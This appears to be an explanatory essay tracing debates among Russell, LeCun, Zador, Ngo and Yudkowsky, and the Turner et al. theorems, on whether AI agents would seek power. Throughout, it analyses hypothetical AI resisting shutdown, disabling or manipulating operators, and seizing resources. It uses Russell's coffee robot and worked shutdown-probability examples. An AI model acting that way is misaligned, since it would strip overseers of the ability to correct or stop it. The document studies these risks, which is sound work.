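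Zador and LeCun made a similar case in their Scientific American essay of September 2019. They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but do not make it want to fight. They argued that intelligence evolved in animals to serve survival, but that in AI it can serve whatever goals people set. They concluded that even in the worst case, a world war fought by robots, humans would still command the robots.

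Zador and LeCun's premise is close to a second thesis in Bostrom's 2012 paper, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This alarmed Bostrom, because a superintelligence might care about nothing except calculating the digits of pi, but Zador and LeCun found it comforting because people would choose the goals. All three agreed that intelligence does not create a wish to rule, but they disagreed about whether people could choose goals that gave a capable machine no reason to seek power.

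### Russell's coffee robot

LeCun shared the essay on Facebook, where several prominent researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. The discussion began when a commenter, Elliot Olds, pointed out that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, since it could not trade while off.

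Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, made the point with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions that move it between states and earn it rewards. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 and that there is a probability p that the human will switch the robot off first. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it presses the button before fetching the coffee, its expected reward is 1. Pressing is better whenever p is above zero, even if p is one in a million. Russell stressed that the robot needs no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power to reach this result.

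LeCun replied that the robot would no longer have a reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. This is Yudkowsky's exception for goals that stay achieved, but it doesn't protect the human before the coffee arrives, and many useful jobs have no clear end. Even an agent with a limited goal might not stop after achieving it. Bostrom gave the example of an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to recount them, because each recount would make success slightly more certain.

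LeCun relied mainly on safeguards. He thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no terms to protect people, and incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding terms later. If the safeguards failed, he said, people could attack the machine physically or build another one to stop it. He asserted that the specialised machine would always win if it had similar computing power, but the outcome could also depend on other factors.

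In the coffee example, the designers could add a penalty, h, as a safeguard against switching off the human. Pressing the button would then be worth 1 − h, so the robot would leave it alone whenever h was larger than p. Since p cannot exceed 1, a penalty of 10 would always be enough. But this works only for harms that the designers thought of. A penalty for pressing the button would not stop the robot from locking the kitchen door to keep the human away from the off switch.

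Zador questioned whether disabling the human was the best plan. People might retaliate, or build robots to defend themselves. If r is the probability that pressing the button leads to retaliation that stops the robot, pressing is worth 1 − r and makes sense only when r is smaller than p. The risk of retaliation is a good reason to expect weak machines to behave, but it offers less protection against machines that can avoid retaliation. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

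LeCun then compared Russell's worry to a warning that cars without brakes would kill people, which he considered true but irrelevant because nobody would build such a car. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, agreed that it would be odd to build a coffee robot that did not rank a life above coffee. Russell replied that developers build machines with the wrong objectives all the time, citing social media systems that select content to maximise clicks.

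LeCun pointed out that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his own point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The case partly supports both of them, since Facebook chose a harmful objective and later replaced it. But the gardening robot, unlike a system that ranks posts, can take into account that engineers might change its objective, and it has a reason to stop them. LeCun's plan to update objectives as problems emerge assumes that the machine will allow the update.

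He also claimed that instrumental subgoals influence behaviour much less than built-in objectives do. His evidence was that solitary animals such as orangutans do not try to dominate. But the reason may be that orangutans do not make long-term plans in which power would be useful. People do make long-term plans, and often work for decades towards things they want only as a means, such as a pension.

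LeCun made a stronger point for the time when he observed that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Developers trained a system to optimise an objective, but the trained system did not use that objective when carrying out its task, so it could not invent new strategies for achieving it. This was true of most AI then in use, and those systems therefore lacked the agency that Russell's argument assumes. But it also weakens the case for safeguards. If a trained system does not use its training objective, adding a protective term to that objective does not guarantee that the system will have protecting people as a goal. LeCun expected future autonomous machines to have objectives that people could modify directly. Today's language models have no such component, because whatever goals they have are spread across their learned weights.

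By the end, the two sides had moved a little closer. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed objective and that people must be able to correct it. He still denied that the risk of accidentally creating an existential threat was high. Zador agreed that giving AI the right values was an important unsolved issue, but considered killer robots a distraction from more serious problems. Russell wanted researchers to stop building machines that optimise fixed objectives and instead build ones that are uncertain about what people want, and so avoid interfering with things whose value is unclear.

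Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had moderated much of the discussion, suggested that the disagreement was partly about acceptable risk. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but Russell was not. Bengio also worried that a greedy or careless person could release a dangerous system even if the problem had a solution, and that more powerful systems would leave less time to correct mistakes.

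### LeCun's later position

LeCun has kept to the evolutionary argument. He told the Financial Times, as CoinGeek reported, that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, even among humans. In a 2023 post described by The Decoder, he noted that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss, and predicted that AI would be a superintelligent collaborator that did not dominate people. The comparison with employees is only partly reassuring, because staff follow instructions for many reasons besides a lack of ambition, including their salaries and the difficulty of taking over the firm.

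After leaving Meta, LeCun founded AMI Labs, which builds AI models of how the physical world works. His recent remarks focus more on what current systems cannot do. In March 2026 he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that he did not see language models as dangerous, because he did not consider them intelligent (Tech Europe, *The entire industry is digging the same trench*, 2026). In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported the following month, he said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that this might make them dangerous.

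An agent that could not predict outcomes would score low on planning and consequentialism, and could not work out that being switched off would stop it from reaching its goal. LeCun's recent argument therefore bears more directly on agency than his essay with Zador did, but he attributes the inability to predict to the design of current systems rather than to their lack of an evolutionary past. His argument also seems too strong, because AI agents now complete long software tasks, which would be very hard without some ability to predict what a change to a program will do.

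Bengio, by contrast, said in January 2026 that his new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". Goldman (2026) writes that he had spent several years among the most alarmed people in the industry, particularly about self-preservation and deception in superintelligent systems.

### No dominance drive, or no power-seeking?

These debates did little to weaken the claim that AI has no dominance drive by default. Russell did not dispute it, and his coffee robot example would be much weaker if the robot had such a drive. But this is only a default. Bostrom noted that an AI made by copying a human brain might inherit human motives, and a developer could also deliberately give an AI a desire for power.

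The stronger claim, that AI would not seek power at all, does not follow. It also requires either that the AI has too little agency to see the uses of power or that its goals contain safeguards that always hold. Pinker, Zador and LeCun mostly relied on safeguards, so their confidence came from their trust in engineers and could not be justified by the history of human evolution.

A more moderate claim is that an AI would seek less power than an equally capable human because it would want power only as a means. This is plausible for an AI with modest goals, which would have little use for a government or an army. It is much less plausible for an AI with very ambitious goals, because evolution gave people restraints as well as ambition. Yudkowsky made this point when he warned against deliberately building a selfish AI. Other instincts limit human selfishness, but an AI that valued only itself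 would be selfish in the way a bacterium is. An AI that wanted power only as a means could likewise lack the sympathy and fear of disgrace that keep most ambitious people from seizing everything they can.

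## 2020 and 2021: Ngo's case for AGIs that understand more and pursue less

Pinker, Zador and LeCun mostly discussed what goals machines would have. Richard Ngo, a former research engineer at DeepMind who later joined OpenAI, asked whether the first AGIs would be very good at pursuing their goals. In *AGI safety from first principles*, he suggested that even superintelligent AGIs might focus less on large-scale goals than humans do.

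In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the idea in online chats hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Ngo proposed that people might build AIs that understand the world significantly better than humans but are significantly less agentic. In 2001, Yudkowsky had wanted a well-designed AI to advance at full speed, but he now thought it extremely difficult to make a powerful AI do what people intend.

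### Agency as something training has to build

Ngo starts by noting that it is hard to separate people's evolved drive towards power from their reasoning about its uses. Humanity conquered the world through many individuals each extending their own influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further afield, without anyone needing to plan over centuries. Instrumental convergence feels obvious to people who save money and can imagine being better at it, but those people also have the evolved drive towards power.

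His underlying claim in *AGI safety from first principles* is that agency, meaning the six traits described earlier, is a set of capabilities that "won't arise without selection for it". His main example is language models, which could already answer a wide range of questions in 2020. He could imagine them learning, with further training, to answer questions no human can without developing any of the six traits. He compares them to the human visual system, which does difficult and useful work without being very goal-directed.

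Ngo accepts that very intelligent systems would acquire agency more easily. A system with a detailed model of the world already has much of what it needs to predict the effects of its actions, and may lack only the tendency to choose actions based on those predictions. He therefore claims that a system's understanding can be more advanced than its agency, by an amount that depends on its training.

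Ngo told Yudkowsky that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was some evidence for his own view because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. He would have been significantly less optimistic if researchers had been able to produce reasoning only by first training systems to act in complex simulated worlds.

In a written statement of his case on 25 September 2021, Ngo also pointed to a longer historical pattern. People once considered chess the pinnacle of human reasoning, but the program that mastered it was useless for almost everything else. Systems that beat people at Go, StarCraft and Dota, or predicted how proteins fold, were also far from general. He expected AI to become superhuman at theorem-proving, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of research before it became generally intelligent.

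This pattern is good evidence that a machine can excel at a task without human-like agency. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because all those systems were narrow. For a system that can learn almost any intellectual task, learning how to get things done might also be easy.

### Moravec's paradox

Ngo supports his claim with Moravec's paradox, the observation that the mental skills that seem most complex to humans are often the easiest for AI, and vice versa. The roboticist Hans Moravec noted in the 1980s that computers could play good draughts but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. The usual explanation is that evolution refined vision and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people don't notice how hard they are, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because brains are not well adapted to it.

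Goals and desires are also ancient. *AGI safety from first principles* therefore infers from the paradox that an AI scientist might be easier to build than an AI with deeply ingrained human features such as desires. People see understanding the world and changing it as closely linked because their ancestors were selected for acting to improve their situation. Ngo thinks this intuition may be wrong about AI, in which case even a system trained by reinforcement learning might not become fully goal-directed when most of its training is answering questions.

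The paradox supports this conclusion only partly. An ancient trait need not be complicated. Pursuing a goal can be as simple as a bacterium swimming towards food or a thermostat holding a temperature. A trait that is hard to program by hand may still be easy to train. By 2021, neural networks trained on labelled photographs were very good at recognising objects, although vision is among the most refined abilities animals have. The paradox is more relevant to complicated parts of agency, such as the mix of memory, motivation and self-control that keeps someone working on a project for years.

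In a reply to a commenter, Ngo also tentatively concluded from the paradox that an AI's goals would resemble high-level human thought more than low-level human thought. An AI might then have a goal it could state in words, such as helping a customer, without anything like hunger or a craving for rank. He added that he was still confused about the question.

### How human brains came to suit power better than science

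Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed three features of human evolution that, in Ngo's view, made people well suited to seeking power and poorly suited to scientific research. The first is that human ancestors led harsh physical lives in which they had to spend all day surviving, and they were not selected for solving mathematics problems. An animal living that way has to keep acting, notice the results and change course when its actions fail.

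Ngo's second feature is the genomic bottleneck, which means that each person has to relearn what their parents already knew. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes, while an adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections. A mother's genes therefore cannot record where she found water or how she made a spear, and her child must be able to learn such things quickly from the surroundings. Ngo thought that with a looser bottleneck, individual humans would have been significantly worse at novel tasks and, in his terms, less agentic.

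A neural network's weights can store an enormous number of specific facts and patterns, and developers can copy all of them to another machine. Training therefore puts less pressure on the network to work things out afresh. Humans, by contrast, have to relearn everything in each generation. This explains why they can cope with new situations, but not what ambitions they use that ability to pursue.

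Social life is the third feature, since human societies rewarded people who sought power. Research on status in small-scale societies supports this, though the link between men's rank and their number of children is modest.

Yudkowsky agreed with the first two points and called the effect of the bottleneck "indisputable". They disagreed about Ngo's suggestion that humans want to take over the world mainly because it resembles things they evolved to do, such as taking over their tribe. Yudkowsky said this was not the only reason, and Ngo agreed. Yudkowsky replied that removing five reasons why something would go wrong doesn't help much if two harder ones remain.

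Ngo inferred from these differences that an AI as good at science as Einstein would be significantly easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. He also thought mathematics was much more a matter of recognising patterns, while running a company requires long-term memory, motivation, awareness of one's own thinking, and coherence over long periods.

Ngo may have overestimated how well evolution prepared people for power on a large scale. Leading a band of foragers depends on knowing every member personally. Taking over a modern country also requires understanding money, law, weapons and bureaucracy, which our distant ancestors never encountered. An AI that had read widely would start with an advantage there, although it might still be worse at holding a coalition together.

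### The red car and the blue car

Yudkowsky replied that nobody could easily build a system that drives red cars very well but is nowhere near able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. A developer might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the ability. He likewise expected a system that became good enough at difficult intellectual work to have most of what it needed to seize power. He noted that humans can design cars even though car design, unlike vision, has no dedicated part of the brain.

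The comparison illustrates his conclusion but gives no independent reason to accept it. We already know that colour makes no difference to driving, but the dispute is about whether the gap between proving theorems and running a government is equally superficial.

Yudkowsky also gave a reason to distrust Ngo's intuition, which was that people who do not know what mental work goes into proving a theorem will imagine that abilities are more separable than they are. Ngo replied that ignorance can also cause the opposite mistake, because people who do not know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be quicker to assume that any mind that can see can also hear.

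Ngo and Yudkowsky then discussed mathematics. Yudkowsky pointed out that mathematicians pursue goals all the time, since they prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. For example, to prove that there are infinitely many primes, Euclid needed a number that no prime in a given finite list divides. He multiplied the whole list together and added 1, and his only reason for multiplying was to get such a number.

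So a theorem-prover needs some of the six traits. It must plan, judge steps by their results within the proof, and change its approach when a route fails. It needs self-awareness much less, and its goal can have almost no scale, because nothing outside the proof has to change. Yudkowsky's observation weakens the idea that mathematics is mostly pattern recognition, but a system could still be excellent at mathematics without being very agentic overall.

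### What Yudkowsky conceded about theorems

Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He thought it was plausibly much easier to build an AI mathematician that was superhuman at formal theorem-proving without being agentic. He imagined a system that had memorised a vast number of fairly shallow proof patterns by practising against itself. An outer program, like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for Go and chess, would direct the search and might not need to reflect on itself. Such a system might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He was not sure it would work, but his theory of intelligence did not rule it out.

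Ngo was considering a more ambitious possibility, an AI that understood mathematics, and perhaps several sciences, more deeply than humans do. This worried Yudkowsky more. He usually regarded the gap in intelligence between a "village idiot" and Einstein as very narrow, but he believed it mattered here. He thought an AGI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world if it were at the village idiot's level, but he was more concerned about one at Einstein's level.

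Ngo cited the mathematician John von Neumann as evidence that great intellectual ability does not come from narrow specialists, because von Neumann also had political opinions and helped develop the theory of utility functions. But von Neumann had an evolved human brain and lived among people, so his case cannot separate the effects of intelligence from those of the history that Ngo thought made humans agentic.

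Much of Yudkowsky's remaining objection concerned strategy. He believed that whoever built AGI first would have to use it to stop others from building a dangerous one, and he saw no way to do that with theorems. He said he would switch to that line of research at once if a machine-readable proof could save the world. This is a good reason to doubt that a harmless theorem-proving AI would make the world safe, but not a reason to doubt that one could be built.

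Yudkowsky gave three reasons why science seemed harder to make safe than mathematics. Humans have to understand and judge scientific results, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. An AI scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world. On many views of science, it also has to design experiments, which means planning actions to gain information.

Ngo replied that these requirements come in degrees. Some physics is hard to distinguish from mathematics, and studying a file of results from the Large Hadron Collider is very different from steering a body through the world. Yudkowsky granted that an AI that only analysed data it had not influenced might be less dangerous than an active scientist. But he thought the kind of mental machinery a task needs mattered, not how much the task uses it. For people in the sixteenth century, making a single mRNA vaccine would have been about as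 hard as making millions, because the hard part is being able to make one at all.

### A plan and the system that writes it

Ngo tried to separate skill at planning from the pursuit of a goal. Suppose a system receives an imaginary situation and writes the best plan for reaching some outcome in it. It must reason about consequences, but it need not choose its words to bring anything about. Ngo would call a system consequentialist only if it also used its problem-solving skills to choose actions that achieved its own goals.

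Yudkowsky answered that this planner might be slightly safer, but that someone could turn it into the dangerous kind by giving it the real situation as its input, which might take a single line of code. He thought the danger comes from a powerful search for actions that lead to a given result, no matter who or what carries them out.

Nate Soares, who moderated the debate, compared a plan that can reliably change history to a laser. The plan's parts must all push in the same direction, and it must correct for obstacles. An attempt to shut the system down is one more obstacle, so a good plan would tend to correct for that too.

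Ngo and Yudkowsky were partly answering different questions. Ngo asked whether the planner itself pursues anything, while Yudkowsky asked whether its plans would be dangerous once someone carried them out. Low agency therefore provides less protection once developers connect the model to tools and tell it to carry out its own plans.

Ngo also suggested that training might lead a system to spend 99% of its effort on its task and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky considered even 1% deadly in a system that could design molecular machines, because that would be enough for it to work out how to kill its operators. His reply applies only to an AI far above human level at engineering, while Ngo was mainly interested in the first systems to surpass people.

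### From handaxes to nuclear power

The argument that agency needs selection depends on how far abilities transfer beyond the tasks that produced them. Ngo asked how much extra reward an AI that designed tiny machines would gain from learning to model humans, compared with getting better at engineering. If the gain were small, training would favour engineering.

Yudkowsky objected that humans did not acquire their abilities in that way. Evolution selected them for chipping flint handaxes and scheming against other people, not for building nuclear power plants, but the genes that helped with those earlier tasks turned out to support nuclear engineering too. He suggested that once people were competing to outwit one another, selection improved their ability to model other minds, and that applying this ability to themselves made them more reflective and their intelligence more general.

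Ngo replied that such wide spillover happens only when a creature has to keep learning new goals in each generation, as the genomic bottleneck requires. Yudkowsky was puzzled by this, and they left the point unresolved. The scheming part of Yudkowsky's story is also doubtful, because studies link the growth of primate and human brains more closely to finding food than to scheming. His broader argument does not depend on it, since toolmaking and foraging were no closer to nuclear physics than politics was.

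Human history includes a clear example of abilities from practical life carrying over to mathematics, but none of a mind shaped by mathematics later taking up politics, because no such mind existed. An AI trained on intellectual work would have to transfer its abilities in that second direction, and handaxes are only indirect evidence that it could.

Ngo used chimpanzees to argue that the reverse transition would be hard. He attributed the gap between chimpanzees and humans to humans' bigger brains, their upbringing in a rich culture, and many small adaptations of motivation and attention that help them learn from that culture, such as an infant's interest in speech. He thought chimpanzees had fairly general intelligence but had not evolved to apply it to skills such as science. He predicted that with human-like motivation and upbringing, they could do a range of manual jobs.

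Ngo then imagined a species no more intelligent than chimpanzees but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival. He claimed it would be superhuman at scientific research. An AI trained only to answer questions, even one with human-level intelligence, would find practical tasks about as hard to learn as chimpanzees find science, because its training never directed its intelligence at influencing the world.

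The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes found this comparison unconvincing because she thought predicting the world and influencing it might have much more in common than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science do. Ngo replied that her objection did not do enough to support Yudkowsky, whose position was more extreme than hers. Barnes said she was only disagreeing with Ngo, not defending Yudkowsky. Her objection is serious, because someone who can accurately predict how a customer will react to each of five offers needs little more to choose the best one.

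### Tallinn's comment on men and women

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, suggested in a comment that differences between men and women might be relevant to Ngo's claim that human brains are well optimised for seeking power, though he found it annoying to rely on Pinker's point. If evolution rewarded power-seeking more in one sex, and that sex now seeks more power at the same level of intelligence, the motive can vary independently of intelligence.

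In his published exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky replied that a female version of himself would still try to save, optimise or take over the world. He wrote that men might do so for "nonsmart reasons", but that sufficiently smart men and women follow the same reasoning. He gave Anna Salamon, a fellow researcher, as an example.

Tallinn's comment and Yudkowsky's reply can both be true. Men could have a stronger drive for rank on average, while people of both sexes with very ambitious goals could still see that influence is useful. Neither man offered data, and Yudkowsky's example comes from a small community whose members joined because they wanted to change the world's future. Anyone may be able to reason that influence would help them change the world, but most intelligent people never act on that reasoning at such a scale. Intelligence alone therefore does not seem to give humans goals of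 that scale.

### Why developers might build agents anyway

Ngo gave several reasons to doubt his own conclusion. Humans developed general intelligence because they had to pursue goals in an open-ended environment, and AI developers might copy that approach by training a system in a complex simulated world or through very long conversations. Systems that thought about the distant effects of their actions would generally do better, so training would favour agency.

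Competition would add to the pressure to be more agentic. An agent must adapt its plans when rivals interfere, and it gains from considering more options over a longer period than they do. But *AGI safety from first principles* notes that the overall effect of interactions among many agents is hard to predict, since interactions among humans also led to altruism.

Customers might also prefer agentic systems. A program that only answers questions accurately is less useful than one that wants its users to understand the world and might notice when they ask the wrong question. The broader the job, the more valuable it is for an AI to find ways of achieving its goal that it wasn't specifically trained to use. If several training methods can produce AGI, Ngo expected economic pressure to favour those that make it most agentic. An AI that could modify itself would also have a reason to become more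 agentic, because that would help it achieve its goals.

Agency could also arise in a group whose members have little of it. A team of specialised AIs might pursue a goal more effectively than any of them could alone, particularly if developers trained them to cooperate. Training them against one another might instead teach each AI to seek influence in the short term.

In 2021, Ngo divided the training likely to lead to AGI into three kinds:

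- *Self-supervised training*, in which a system learns from text, code and video.
- *Task-based reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for doing well on bounded tasks, probably according to human feedback.
- *Open-ended reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for achieving long-term goals in rich environments.

Ngo attributed most of the risk of catastrophe to AGIs trained mainly by the open-ended method. He thought such a catastrophe was a long way off, because feedback on long real-world projects arrives slowly and rich artificial environments would be hard to create. Yudkowsky doubted that creating environments would hold developers back much, since difficult problems are usually easier to set than to solve.

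The case for less agentic AGIs therefore depends on how developers train them. Training AGIs to answer questions may produce little agency, but companies may not stop there. The fact that AGIs did not evolve through competition matters less if developers deliberately give them long tasks, rivals and rewards.

### Goals that grow

Even without such training, an AI might develop goals larger in scale than the tasks it was trained on. Training cannot directly select for goals on the largest scale, because no training environment will match the size or duration of everything people want AI to do. But evolution did not select for such goals in humans either, and some people now spend their lives trying to influence the whole world, while some hope to affect events thousands of years ahead.

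Someone who inherits a motive to lead their tribe can come to want to lead a nation once they learn that nations exist, with no further natural selection. The motive depends on concepts such as followers, rivals and authority, which apply equally well to a nation. *AGI safety from first principles* argues more generally that an agent's goals are framed in whatever concepts it has, so when those concepts extend to new situations, the goals do too.

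Ngo described three ways this might happen in AI. A system trained in a simulation could transfer its attitudes about things there to their counterparts in the much larger real world. One that was always rewarded for gathering resources could acquire the goal of amassing as many as possible. One trained against opponents could keep trying to beat them on a far larger scale. He also expected researchers to encourage larger-scale goals, because an AI that ran a company would have to care about worldwide results over years or decades.

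But Ngo did not think that every goal would grow in this way. A commenter asked why an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis would not seize resources to do so. Ngo replied with the example of putting a cup on a table. If that somehow required him to bring about world peace, he would shrug and give up. He would do so because, like the person who wants a coffee, he understood the goal as applying only in ordinary circumstances, not because he had safe values. For a task such as managing a particular factory, he thought it more natural for an AI to understand its goal in the same limited way.

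The commenter challenged both parts of this answer, arguing first that a strategy missing from training can still appear later, since humans launch rockets even though nobody trained them to. The commenter also said that an AI would need common sense to recognise a reasonable limit, and that this seemed to assume the AI was already aligned. Ngo answered that it might be very hard to train a useful AI without common sense, since a system cannot follow human instructions well unless it understands what people mean by them.

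His answer makes it plausible that ordinary goals stay limited by default. It is less reassuring about agents that developers reward for overcoming every obstacle, because those agents would learn to give up in fewer circumstances.

Because goals can grow, the lack of an evolved dominance drive rules out only one route to large-scale ambition. Evolution gave humans a desire for status in small groups, and language and reasoning enlarged it, so a wish to lead a tribe could grow into a wish to rule. An AI without that desire would not become ambitious in this way, but its other goals, such as finishing a proof or raising a company's profits, could also grow.

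### Coherence and self-awareness outside training

Ngo's most testable prediction is that an AI trained on short tasks would struggle with much longer ones. He asked Yudkowsky to imagine an AI that learned to do scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. It would understand the data very well, but after running for a week or a month it would lose coherence and forget what it was doing. He argued that long-term memory is a specific skill, so an AI that never needed it in training would not acquire it.

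Yudkowsky doubted that the limit would hold. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on stretches of about 380 words or word fragments, later handled about 4,000. This tenfold extension did not surprise Ngo. A hundredfold one would have surprised him a little, though he assumed it would happen eventually. Neither would have surprised Yudkowsky. For an AI trained on eight-hour tasks, a tenfold extension would mean two 40-hour working weeks and a hundredfold extension about five months, which is long enough to manage a substantial project.

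Carl Shulman, another participant, noted in comments on Ngo's write-up that reducing the error rate at each step could have a disproportionate effect on long chains of reasoning, including in management and strategy. This suggests that coherence could improve without special training. If any uncorrected error ruins a project, an AI with a 1% chance of error at each step would complete 100 steps about 37% of the time and 1,000 steps almost never. With a 0.1% chance, it would complete 100 steps about 90% of the time and 1,000 steps about 37% of the time. An AI that became more reliable at short tasks would then also become much better at long ones. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, which would help them further.

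The claim that the first AGIs will be weak at long projects also depends on how AGI is defined. When Filan (2022), in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, asked what makes intelligence general, one of the possible criteria Ngo gave was the ability to act coherently over days, weeks or months as well as hours. By that standard, a brilliant scientific system that stopped acting coherently after a week would not be fully general. The claim therefore needs a definition that gives more weight to the range of tasks a system can do than to their length.

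Ngo made a similar prediction about self-awareness. Almost every organism has some model of itself, but he thought that an AI would be very unlikely to develop one without significant pressure to do so. It might solve scientific problems with little awareness that it was an AI or that people were training it. Yudkowsky thought that training could easily produce self-modelling if it was even slightly useful for the task.

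### What each side expected

Success in mathematics does little to decide between the two views. On 25 September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, so even such a proof would fit both views. Long practical projects are a better test, as long as the AI did not train on similar ones. If it did, its success would fit Ngo's claim that agency appears when training selects for it.

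After the debate, Ngo was more worried about AI risk, mainly because he had become less optimistic that governments could control it. He found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he had expected. Later results from trained agents bear on several of the main predictions, which are listed below.

| Date | Subject | Ngo | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Question-answering models | Could surpass human knowledge with none of the six traits | No prediction in the 2020 report |
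| 5 September 2021 | Science compared with seizing power | Einstein-level science is significantly easier to build | Broadly true, but people overestimate the gap |
| 5 September 2021 | Mathematics compared with executive work | Mathematics comes first, because executives need memory, motivation and long coherence | Theorem-proving could come early without much agency; most profitable work is more dangerous |
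| 5 September 2021 | Work longer than the training tasks | An AI trained for hours or days loses coherence after a week or a month | Coherence could extend a hundredfold beyond training |
| 5 September 2021 | Self-modelling | Weak unless training selects for it | Could arise by accident if slightly useful |
| 5 September 2021 | After roughly human-level AGI | Great wealth and useful scientific advances come first | Probably less than five years until an AGI could destroy the world |
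| 25 September 2021 | Order of achievements | Superhuman theorem-proving, programming and much research precede AGI | The Riemann hypothesis could fall early; designing molecular machines is a different order of problem |
| 25 September 2021 | A question-answering AI given practical tasks | About as hard as teaching chimpanzees science | The abilities behind its answers could generalise dangerously |

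## 2019 to 2025: the mathematics of seeking power without a drive for it

Russell's coffee robot showed that a machine with one particular goal could have a reason to disable the person who might switch it off, but not how common such goals are. Turner, Smith and colleagues addressed that question with theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They mention LeCun and Zador among the sceptics who might attribute fears of power-seeking AI to a habit of imagining machines as human. They conclude instead that the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the agent's environment.

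### A choice between shutdown and three later outcomes

Their setting is the Markov decision process, the model Russell used for his robot. It has a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions to earn as much reward as possible over time. Nothing in the model represents an instinct or a wish for rank.

A small example illustrates most of the argument. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later pick the best of three others. We know nothing about the agent's goal, so we treat the values it assigns to the four outcomes as independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the agent accepts shutdown with probability 1/4 and stays on with probability 3/4.

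Any one of the later outcomes has only an even chance of being better than shutdown. Staying on is better more often because the agent can then choose from three outcomes.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent can do from there, averaged over many possible goals. In symbols, the power of a state s is

(1 − g)/g × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward an agent starting in s can collect under a given reward function, and R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start. The discount factor, g, multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. Subtracting R(s) removes the one reward the agent cannot affect, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as g approaches 1.

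With no discounting, shutdown in the example has a power of 1/2, the average of one random value. Staying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random values. An action counts as power-seeking if it leads to states with more power, so an agent that stays on is seeking power in this sense, whatever it plans to do next.

### The symmetry argument

The example also works when the values are not spread evenly. Any four different values, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on.

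Turner and colleagues call the set of all such rearrangements an orbit. Their proof takes a reward function that makes shutdown the best choice and swaps the value of shutdown with that of another outcome, which produces one that makes staying on the best choice. Different starting functions lead to different results, so an orbit can never contain more functions that make shutdown best than functions that make staying on best.

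Their main conclusion concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, so delays do not matter to them. Suppose such an agent could either end up in a state it can never leave, such as shutdown, or settle permanently somewhere else. In every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour settling elsewhere as favour that state. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who walks into a ghost reaches a single "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, although few of them resemble the game's actual score.

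Turner and colleagues also proved a version that holds for any discount factor. It requires one action to offer an exact copy of every future that the other offers, including the timing, and few realistic environments meet that condition.

Even in these models, more power is not always better, because an agent that knows what it wants has no use for options it will never take. In one example, one route leads to three final outcomes and another leads to only two of the same three. The first route has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the best choice for only a third of randomly chosen goals.

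The word "most" counts every reward function in an orbit equally, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers do not choose reward functions at random. They wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, and they only conjectured that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Patience and training

The result depends heavily on the agent's time horizon. Suppose the agent has to wait for the later outcome and multiplies its value by a discount factor g. It now stays on only if gM is greater than r. Because r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below gM is gM, and M averages 3/4. The probability of staying on is therefore 0.75g, which drops below one half when g is less than 2/3. An agent that discounted the future by 10% a day would have a less than even chance of staying on if the later outcome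 were four days away.

Training can have a similar effect. Suppose there is no discounting, but training adds a bonus b to the value of accepting shutdown. The agent then stays on only if M is greater than r + b, which has probability 3/4 − b + b⁴/4. A bonus of 0.5 reduces this probability to about 0.27.

| Change to the example | Probability of staying on |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Discount factor of 0.9 | 0.68 |
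| Discount factor of 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Bonus of 0.25 for accepting shutdown | 0.50 |
| Bonus of 0.5 for accepting shutdown | 0.27 |
| Ten later outcomes instead of three | 0.91 |
| Ten later outcomes and a bonus of 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Three later outcomes that all have the same value | 0.50 |

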